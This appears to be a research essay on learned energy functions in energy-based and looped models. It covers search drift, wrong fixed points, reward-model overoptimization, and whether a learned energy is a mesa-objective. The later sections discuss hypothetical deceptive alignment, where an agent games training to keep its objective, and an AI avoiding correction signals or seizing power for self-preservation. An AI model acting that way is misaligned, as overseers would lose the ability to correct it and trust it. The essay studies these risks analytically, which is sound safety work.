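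The models had learned to compute the answer but not to preserve it in later loops. When the training loss was instead computed on the answer at one random position in each sequence, accuracy after 64 loops was 99.8%. Answers at early positions are ready well before the last loop, so this loss rewards the model for preserving them. In a separate comparison, randomizing the number of training loops raised accuracy after 64 loops from 30.0% to 85.6%, with nearly the same average number of loops. This is consistent with the effect of random step counts in the derivation.

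Large looped language models also benefit from extra iterations within the range of depths used in training, according to *There Is No Free Loop* (2026). But some designs can go beyond that range. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) changes how a model similar to TRM connects its iterations so that it can run far longer. Energy-Based Reasoners kept improving on Sudoku in searches about 17 times longer than any in training.

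### Spurious minima and wrong fixed points

A search can also stop too early, in a spurious minimum. The equivalent in a looped model is a wrong fixed point, a state that decodes to a wrong answer but that the update leaves unchanged.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found wrong fixed points in HRM, the looped model that solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme. On hard puzzles, HRM's error often stayed flat for many iterations and then dropped abruptly to zero. During the flat stretch, the latent state stayed near a wrong fixed point, and in some puzzles it never left. In one puzzle with a correct and a wrong fixed point, the state moved to whichever was closer to its starting position.

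To find out why the state stays at these points, Ren and Liu counted the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box. This count is zero only for a valid board. It had a shallow local minimum around the wrong fixed point they examined. The count rose slightly and then fell to zero along the straight line from there to the correct fixed point. HRM's updates therefore resemble descent on this count, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM performs such an optimization.

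HRM also failed on very easy puzzles. Ren and Liu gave it boards with one empty row or even a single empty cell, and it stayed at the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it never found the missing digit. They attribute this to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles, so HRM was rarely trained on nearly finished boards. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

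Making more attempts at each puzzle reduced the errors from wrong fixed points. Renaming the digits gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes as a new one, and a majority vote over the original and nine renamed versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the partly solved puzzles and votes from ten stages of training raised it to 96.9%.

More searches help only if the spurious minimum has a higher energy than the correct answer. If its energy is lower, as with some of IRED's invalid Sudoku boards, more searches make the model more likely to return it.

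### Misleading candidates in a wide selection

A small calculation shows how selection can help at first and then do harm. Suppose a share c of searches end at a correct answer and a share p at a misleading candidate with even lower energy. The rest end at ordinary wrong answers with high energy. Selection among n candidates succeeds if none is misleading and at least one is correct, which has probability

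(1 − p)^n − (1 − p − c)^n

The table uses c = 50%.

| Candidates | Success with p = 2% | Success with p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

When misleading candidates are rarer, the peak moves to a larger number of candidates, but it doesn't disappear.

Energy-based transformers show the beginning of this pattern. Early in training, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing between two. Gladstone and colleagues suspect that the larger set sometimes included an adversarial candidate, a poor prediction with low energy. They conclude that the models became less adversarial with more training data, because the advantage of using ten candidates grew.

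That reading is reasonable for up to ten candidates, but the models might still fail when selecting among thousands, because a wider search can expose rarer errors. On Sudoku, Energy-Based Reasoners select almost as well as an oracle, but that result also comes from small numbers of runs.

### Long Langevin searches leave realistic images

The clearest early evidence that an energy can fail beyond the searches used to train it comes from image models. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) studied contrastive training in which the wrong answers came from short Langevin searches on the model's own energy, for example 100 steps from random noise. These searches produced realistic images. When they ran for much longer, the images became garish and oversaturated, and their energy fell well below that of real photographs.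 Nijkamp and colleagues found this defect in all the earlier models of this kind that they examined.

The cause is similar to that of the drift in the derivation. With little noise, training adjusted the size of the gradient so that the total distance covered in L steps matched the distance from a noise image to a real one, and doubling L roughly halved the movement per step. Training had therefore shaped the energy to give a path of fixed length from noise to images, and the minimum could be anywhere beyond the end of that path. Despite this, a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), used the short search itself as an image generator.

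Nijkamp and colleagues also trained the first models of this type whose images stayed realistic during long searches. They matched the noise to the scale of variation in the data, used 500 steps, and stored 10,000 images so that each search continued an earlier one. Starting from fresh noise every time would have required about 20,000 steps.

Later work treats the mismatch as a general problem. *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020) points out that samples from a finite search can be arbitrarily far from the distribution that the energy defines. The error depends on the step size, the number of steps and the starting point, so it is hard to estimate. *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) adjusts the sampling temperature during training instead of assuming that short searches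 reach equilibrium.

### Comparison with learned reward models

Developers of language models have a similar problem with reward models, networks that learn from human comparisons to score a model's answers. Optimizing an answer for a high score improves it at first but can then make it worse, which is known as overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For selection of the best of n answers, the gain in gold reward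 followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (α is not the step size). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using results from selecting among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Proxies trained on more data were harder to overoptimize.

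For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, grows slowly with n, from 0.44 for two answers to 1.18 for ten and 3.16 for 60,000.

Choosing the lowest-energy candidate is best-of-n selection with the energy as the proxy, so the comparison is closest here. If energy-based transformers followed the best-of-n curve and ten candidates did worse than two, the peak would be below d = 0.81, which corresponds to about four candidates. Nobody appears to have fitted the curve to a learned energy, but this would be easy to test with the published models.

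The true reward declines only if the proxy is especially wrong where its scores are extreme, as it is for a misleading candidate with very low energy. By contrast, Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score still raises the expected true reward, but by less than the proxy score increases.

The analogy to reward models is weaker for drift. People train a reward model to rank answers, and optimization later reaches answers that it ranks incorrectly. Unrolled training doesn't train the energy to rank answers. It shapes the energy so that descending it leads to the right answer in a given number of steps. In the derivation, the fault was already present at the end of training, before anyone ran a longer search.

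Newer results extend the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

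√(min(log M, K))

so optimization beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. If learned energies behave similarly, more training data will make wider selection safe, but the quality of the selected answers will improve slowly.

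### What the remedies can fix

Replay and varied step counts address drift by training the energy at points that a longer search will reach. The evidence for them is good in looped models and the image models, but uneven in energy-based transformers, where the replay buffer made little difference.

Noise can move a search out of a shallow spurious minimum, but only if the model has been trained to handle it. Ren and Liu found that random changes to HRM's latent state usually disrupted it, so they changed the puzzles instead. Energy-Based Reasoners train with noise at every step and tolerate it at test time.

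Contrastive training on adversarial wrong answers, found by searching the model's own energy, directly targets spurious minima and misleading candidates. But it can only raise the energy where those searches go. The image models were already trained this way, with searches of 100 steps, and their energies still failed beyond that point. The training searches need to go about as far as the searches at test time, or continue from stored candidates. The convergence loss in Energy-Based Reasoners has the same limitation.

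Stopping early avoids drift if the user knows when to stop. In the derivation's example, choosing the number of steps by testing on familiar data would give two, but the harder input needs five. Stopping only when the gradient is small would let the search drift to 1.33. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on the KL divergence acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward attainable at a given divergence.

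Stopping parts of a computation separately is also risky. In models that otherwise kept their answers well, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's internal state as soon as its answer became readable. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%, but freezing the states four loops later did no harm. The later computation evidently still depended on changes in a state after its answer became readable.

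### Whether the energy can give a warning

An unusually high energy at the end of the search can be a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Gladstone and colleagues describe the higher energies of random text as the model knowing what it doesn't know, but they compared only two sequences. Familiar text can also have high energy if it is hard to predict.

However, you can't identify a misleading candidate by its high energy, because the search selected it for its low energy. In the drift example, too, the energy falls smoothly as the candidate moves past the correct answer.

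Unusually low energy can be a better warning. The oversaturated images had much lower energies than real photographs, so a lower limit based on the training images would have flagged them. CRAM's threshold on Sudoku is an upper limit, and a user could add a lower one. But unrolled training doesn't make energies comparable between inputs, and drift in a shallow valley may stay within the normal range.

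A check that does not depend on the same energy would be more reliable. Where the rules are known, a program can check the answer against them. Otherwise, several models can vote. Ren and Liu combined ten versions of HRM saved during a single training run, and this alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.2%, so the versions must have failed on partly different puzzles. Separately trained energies might differ more, and disagreement between their answers could then show that a search had found an error that only one of them has.

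## Whether a learned energy is an inner objective

When a longer search on a learned energy returns a worse answer, the search is working as intended but minimizing the wrong quantity. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same pattern in mesa-optimizers, whose abilities can carry over to new situations when their objectives do not. If a learned energy is an inner objective in this sense, their arguments about how such objectives go wrong apply to existing models.

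### The definition applied to four systems

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches a space for elements that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The elements may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". A mesa-optimizer must also have arisen in training because searching helped with the task.

An energy-based transformer fits the general definition well. It uses gradient descent to search over next-token probability distributions, and a network scores the candidate at each step. But a search of two or three steps compares very few candidates. The System 1 variant also takes the step number as an input, so it may have a different objective at each step.

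An Energy-Based Reasoner searches over latent states, which the words "or similar" seem to cover. But its energy function scores those states rather than the boards decoded from them. To rank two boards by energy, one would have to find the lowest energy among all the states that decode to each board, then compare the two values.

The least-squares layer in MesaNet is a harder case. It fits a linear model to the keys and values so far by minimizing regularized squared error, but it never computes that error. Instead, it solves the equations that hold at the minimum, so the objective the designers wrote down is only implicit in the running program. MesaNet solves these equations by improving an approximate solution step by step. Inverting the matrix directly would give the same output without trying any candidates, so the layer could count as an optimizer with one solver and not with the other.

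A planner such as LeWorldModel's searches over action sequences, and its objective is the planning cost. The neural network only makes predictions, while an ordinary program runs the search and measures the distance to the goal. The optimizer is therefore the network and the program together, not the network alone.

| System | What it searches | What scores the candidates | What training determines |
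|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based transformer | next-token distributions | a transformer | the energy |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | latent states | a transformer | the energy and the readout |
| Least-squares layer | linear models | squared error with a regularizer | the keys and values |
| World-model planner | action sequences | distance to an encoded goal | the encoder and the world model |

Engineers wrote the search in all four, so they fit the general definition of an optimizer, though the least-squares layer is a doubtful case. None of them clearly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

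### The case for calling it an inner objective

Training can select an energy in the same indirect way that it would select a mesa-optimizer's objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested optimizations. With a loss J and an energy E, unrolled training has the same form:

θ\* = argmin over θ of the average of J(ŷ(θ), y⁺)

ŷ(θ) ≈ argmin over y of E_θ(x, y)

Two energies that lead the search to the same answers on the training data have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

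Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If nothing else turns on the lamp, an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamplight. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the data do identify the right objective. But training depends only on the agent's behavior, so it doesn't favor either agent.

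Contrastive training and denoising avoid part of this problem because they compute the loss from the energy's values or slopes. The paper discusses a similar remedy, training a model directly to predict the base objective and having a powerful built-in search use its predictions. Training then favors accurate predictions even where inaccurate ones would happen to produce good behavior. The learned objective can still be wrong on unfamiliar data, because many functions fit the training examples equally well.

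This suggests that energies from unrolled training should depend more on the search used in training than energies from contrastive training do. But the contrastively trained image models of Nijkamp and colleagues also came to depend on the length of their training searches.

Researchers can also separate a learned energy from its search by keeping the network that computes the energy and minimizing it with a different method. In a mesa-optimizer that arose unplanned, they would first have to find the objective among the weights. In this respect, a learned energy is a clearer example of an explicitly represented objective than anything researchers have found in an ordinary language model.

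### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to calling a learned energy an inner objective is that the designers wrote the search. Hubinger and colleagues present built-in optimization as a way to reduce the incentive for mesa-optimization, which implies that the two differ. Later in the paper, however, they suggest that a built-in search may let engineers "directly specify or train the mesa-objective", so they also use that term for a learned objective in a designed search.

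The objection matters less if one separates the paper's two safety problems. The first is that a model may run a search nobody intended, which doesn't apply to a designed search. The second is that the search may optimize the wrong objective, which can happen even when people designed the search.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about what he calls steered optimizers. Programmers write an algorithm that learns about the world, plans and acts, while a separate mechanism sends it rewards or other signals to shape its goals. The programmers know the algorithm but not the goals it has formed at a given time. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly this way, with older regions steering the neocortex. A person who refuses a drug for fear of addiction is avoiding a signal that would give them a new goal. A steered AI might likewise avoid or manipulate the signals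 meant to correct it.

Most energy-based models are not steered optimizers, because their weights stay fixed while they run. LeCun's 2022 proposal comes closer, since its critic keeps learning to predict the built-in cost. The comparison still shows that learned goals can differ from intended ones even if no search emerges during training.

A second objection is that an energy ranks predictions, while the worrying cases involve preferences about the world. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. In an energy-based transformer, low energy means that a token fits the text so far. Even a perfect search would only return the distribution that best fits that text, regardless of its effects on the world.

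Text can have consequences if it contains plans or commands that another program carries out, but the energy still ranks it by fit. The objection therefore largely holds for energy-based transformers and puzzle solvers, but it fails for planners, whose cost function ranks predicted states of the world.

A learned energy could be an objective even though its landscape changes with every input. The landscape for one Sudoku puzzle is useless for another, but both come from the same function E(x, y), with a different puzzle as x. Similarly, a chess program gives different moves the highest score in different positions, though its objective is always to win.

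A more important limit behind this objection is that the search can change the output y but not the input x. The search doesn't favor easy inputs over hard ones, and the energies of different inputs may not be comparable. A system that chose its own inputs to lower its total energy would have a much broader objective. It might, for example, steer a conversation towards predictable topics.

The network that computes the energy could itself contain an optimizer. Small transformers have learned to fit linear models inside their layers, so a transformer that outputs an energy could too. The energy would still be an objective, but an overseer who understood the outer search might miss the inner one.

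Hubinger and colleagues expect a strong built-in search to leave less for a hidden one to do, but their own simple model of training doesn't imply this. In the model, training has P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the remaining options. The environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Finding a learned algorithm that can do x bits of search costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest evenly among the situations. Each situation then receives

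(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training chooses x to make this as large as possible. With P = 100, N = 10 and f(x) = x², the best x is 5, which gives 12.5 bits compared with 10 bits for no learned search. A free built-in search of b bits adds b to the total whatever x is, so the best x is still 5.

The hidden search loses its value only if extra optimization has diminishing returns. This is plausible when the built-in search already solves the problem, as on Sudoku, but less so for an energy-based language model that takes two steps per token.

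### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try any option, evaluate it, and try again, and only the final choice matters. One example is simulated annealing, a random search that gradually accepts fewer bad moves. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world, and every decision along it counts.

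Minimizing an energy is selection, because the program can discard every candidate except the last. Writing text with an energy-based transformer is closer to control, because each finished token becomes part of the context for the next and the model can't withdraw it. The energy applies only to the choice of each token, and no energy scores the whole text.

A planner that replans as it goes uses selection inside a controller. The search succeeds if it finds a plan with a low predicted cost, but the controller succeeds only if the plan works. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory. The model-simulator gap that Agrawal and colleagues measured quantifies this difference.

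Demski also questions defining optimizers by selection alone. A missile could predict a target's path with a simple world model and steer by a fixed formula. It would pursue the target effectively, but under Hubinger and colleagues' definition it would have no objective because it does not search.

Looped models raise the same difficulty. HRM contains no explicit energy, although its updates resemble descent on one, while an Energy-Based Reasoner is built to take gradient steps on an energy. The definition classifies the two differently, yet either can settle on an incorrect board. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search makes a system's objective coherent, but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

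Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of object. Both are useful for a planner, since we can analyze it as selection to learn what the cost favors and as control to learn whether the agent reaches its goal.

### Recovery from a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not mention an internal objective. One of the examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it still arrives at the same answer.

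The square-root search from the first section behaves similarly. If someone changes the candidate from 1.849 to 3, the next two steps bring it to 1.80 and then 1.91, and it continues to 2. If someone changes it to −0.5, it goes to the other root, −2. But from any value above about 5.39, the first step overshoots so far that the search diverges. The range from which a system can recover therefore depends on the step size as well as the energy.

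Flint proposes three ways to describe such systems. Robustness is how large a disturbance a system can absorb, and in how many directions. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part doing the optimizing from the part being optimized. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can redirect the system to a different target.

Energy-based models are highly dual, because the candidate being optimized is separate from the weights and update rule that optimize it. World-model planners are also easy to retarget by giving them a new goal image. Robustness varies more. Energy-Based Reasoners tolerate random disturbances that HRM does not, while an energy-based transformer that takes only two steps has little time to recover from a disturbance.

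On Flint's account, the system's target also differs from the one it was trained to reach. In the drift example, the target is 1.33, because the system ends up there from many starting points. It returns the correct answer, 1, only if someone stops the process at the right moment.

### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

LeCun sees explicit objectives as a way to make AI safer. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said language models depend on fine-tuning. Brown University (2026) quotes his warning that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

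He also argues that training on examples can't cover every case. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he describes a long tail of unusual questions on which a fine-tuned language model may suddenly fail. A planner with a world model can instead plan a sequence of actions for a situation it has never encountered. He extends the argument to safety by adding guardrails to the cost function. According to Digital Watch's summary in *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun believes such systems would be safe by construction, with a risk comparable to that of air travel.

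A guardrail in the cost prevents the planner from choosing plans it predicts will break the rule. But suppose a robot must stay at least 1 meter from people, and passing closer is faster. The planner will choose a plan predicted to pass at exactly 1 meter. If the world model overestimates distances as often as it underestimates them, the robot will come too close about half the time.

Adding a margin of two standard deviations would lower this to about 2% if the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to the choice of plan. But a search over many plans favors those whose distance the model overestimates. Engineers can measure this effect in familiar conditions and widen the margin, and a comparison with aircraft could work on this basis, but the measurements are less useful in situations unlike those tested.

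Byrnes objects that LeCun never explained in his 2022 proposal how to write a built-in cost that would make a powerful AI controllable or kind. Some of the suggested drives could do the opposite. If a low battery has a high cost and people might refuse to recharge it, the lowest-cost plan may be to secure an electricity supply that people can't control. Removing that drive would not be enough, because many other goals also make power and self-preservation useful.

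Kindness is hard to write as a formula, but one could train a classifier on video that people labeled for signs of joy, praise and pain, then freeze it and use its output as a built-in cost. Byrnes argues that a capable planner might find that drugged people who praise it constantly score very well, or that manipulated video scores better than any real scene. Freezing the classifier stops it from drifting but doesn't correct its mistakes. The critic adds another source of error because it must estimate costs for plans unlike those it was trained on.

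*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems. The disagreement is partly about whether finding the missing cost function is an ordinary engineering task or an unsolved scientific problem.

Existing planners support part of Byrnes's argument. On the Wall task, the search exploited an error in the world model even though people had specified the distance formula. But these planners push blocks and cross mazes, and their costs don't depend on people, so they provide no evidence about escape from human control. LeCun's claim has the best support where a user wants to change the objective, as with DINO-WM's goal images. An explicit cost is easy to replace, but it may still be hard to choose one that remains safe under a strong search.

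### Kinds of misalignment in a learned energy

An inner objective is pseudo-aligned when it agrees with the base objective only on familiar data. Hubinger and colleagues divide pseudo-alignment into three kinds, and they treat deceptive alignment as an especially dangerous form of it.

In proxy alignment, the objective favors something that correlates with the intended goal during training. Their example is a cleaning robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but it might later vacuum the soil from a potted plant. The early Energy-Based Reasoner whose maze energy could favor long detours fits this description, because marking path cells had served as a proxy for solving the maze. The latent distance in LeWorldModel is also a proxy, but people chose its formula, so its failure is only partly due to learning.

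Approximate alignment arises when the model can't represent the base objective exactly. CRAM gives the clearest evidence, because its pairwise costs provably can't represent some small problems. Small errors in the summed energies of Oarga and Du also fit this category. With larger networks, it is harder to tell whether the network couldn't represent the right energy or training failed to find it.

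Suboptimality alignment means that a model behaves well because its search is limited. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to reduce the total amount of matter in existence. It cleans rooms because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it would stop if it learned otherwise.

Learned energies provide unusually good evidence for this kind. The image models of Nijkamp and colleagues and CRAM's maze model gave good answers only because their searches stopped short of the lowest energy. Improving the search without changing the energy makes their results worse.

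Deceptive alignment would require much more. The model would need to have an objective that extends beyond its next weight update, represent that training selects for some base objective, and expect the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose objective is to reach corner B, while training rewards reaching corner A. The agent has five episodes, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

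The energies in the systems above cannot produce this behavior by themselves, because they score candidates for a single input and contain no term for what happens in later episodes. A low-energy wrong answer may fool a user, but no part of the system has calculated that fooling the user will preserve the energy function. A hidden optimizer inside a large energy network, or a powerful planner with long-term goals, could conceivably be deceptive, but no experiment on these models provides evidence of either.

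### What an explicit energy offers an overseer

Reading the energy works well if it is as simple as CRAM's. A transformer's energy is explicit in a weaker sense, because we can compute its value but can't read its weights as rules. CRAM's maze model shows that even a readable energy can mislead someone who ignores the search that minimizes it.

An overseer can also score candidates of their choice without running the search. For a planner, they might score a plan that reaches the goal safely, one that reaches it faster by breaking a rule, and one that does nothing. Comparing the energies would show how the planner ranks these plans before it acts. This is less of an advantage for text, because an ordinary language model also assigns a probability to any continuation an overseer writes.

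Hubinger and colleagues describe a way to examine many such scores at once. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true rewards for the same trajectories. A learned reward that rises steadily with the true one suggests alignment, and departures from this pattern suggest misalignment. The same plot for an energy should include candidates from much longer searches than those used in training, because spurious minima are most likely to appear there.

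Editing the energy is attractive because a user can add a term without retraining the model, but the size of that term is hard to choose. If a forbidden answer's energy is 0.5 below that of the best permitted answer for one input and 5 below for another, a penalty of 2 gives the permitted answer the lower energy only for the first input. Fixed penalties are therefore unreliable when energies are not comparable between inputs. A rule that removes forbidden candidates avoids this problem, but only if a program can recognize them.

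One can keep a learned energy and change the search, as in the earlier Sudoku work with exact solvers that Hoover and colleagues cite. This is useful when the original search is slow or gets stuck. But a better search is safe only if the energy's lowest points are also good answers. A model with suboptimality alignment behaves well only because of a limitation in its search, so improving the search could make it behave badly.

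Gladstone and colleagues also argue that using one network as both generator and verifier resolves a problem with separate verifiers, which invite adversarial behavior where a generator finds answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Their evidence covers small searches, and the combination has a disadvantage for oversight. The model finds every answer by descending the same energy that it later uses to score it, so an error in the energy affects both the answer and its score, and an overseer still needs a check from outside the model.

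### Tests that would separate the positions

One experiment would be to train the same energy network twice, once by unrolled training and once by contrastive training, then minimize both energies with methods not used in training, such as smaller steps, random search and, for small puzzles, an exact solver. If the answers stay good under every method, the energy alone accounts for the system's objective. If they get worse while the energy falls, the effective objective also includes the step size and the stopping rule. Because unrolled training is nested, its energy should do worse in this test.

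Another experiment would recreate the red doors example from the first section by training a model on Sudoku boards in which both long diagonals also happen to contain every digit once. Each test puzzle would have a single solution, which would break this extra rule. A model that has learned the extra rule as part of its energy should give the true solution a high energy and settle on a board that respects the diagonals but breaks an ordinary rule. A model that is merely confused should settle on a high-energy board with scattered errors.

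A looped model trained on the same boards would be the control. If it produced boards with correct diagonals just as often, the explicit energy would make the failure easier to measure but would not be its cause. If the energy-based model produced such boards more consistently, especially after longer searches, that would support the view that an explicit objective makes errors more coherent.

A third test is how much the search contributes to finding the answer. The energy ‖y − f(x)‖² / 2σ² from the first section can be built from any ordinary predictor f. Such a model has an explicit objective and a search, but the network has already computed the answer, f(x), before the search begins. A large energy network might also compute the answer before the search, in a way that is harder to detect.

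To check, researchers could run the network once with a random candidate and train a simple decoder to read the final answer from its internal activations. If the decoder is as accurate as the full search, the search may only be retrieving an answer the network has already computed. The researchers would then need to change that internal answer and see whether the energy minimum moves with it. If it does, calling the energy an inner objective would be technically correct but explain little about how the model solves problems.

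The last test would look for preferences about future inputs. Suppose two words are equally likely in the training data, but one leads to predictable text and the other to random text. An energy-based transformer that only fits the next token should choose them equally often. If it chose the word that leads to predictable text more often, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same text did not, the model would also be favoring low energy at later tokens. Its objective would extend beyond the single input that the energy scores.
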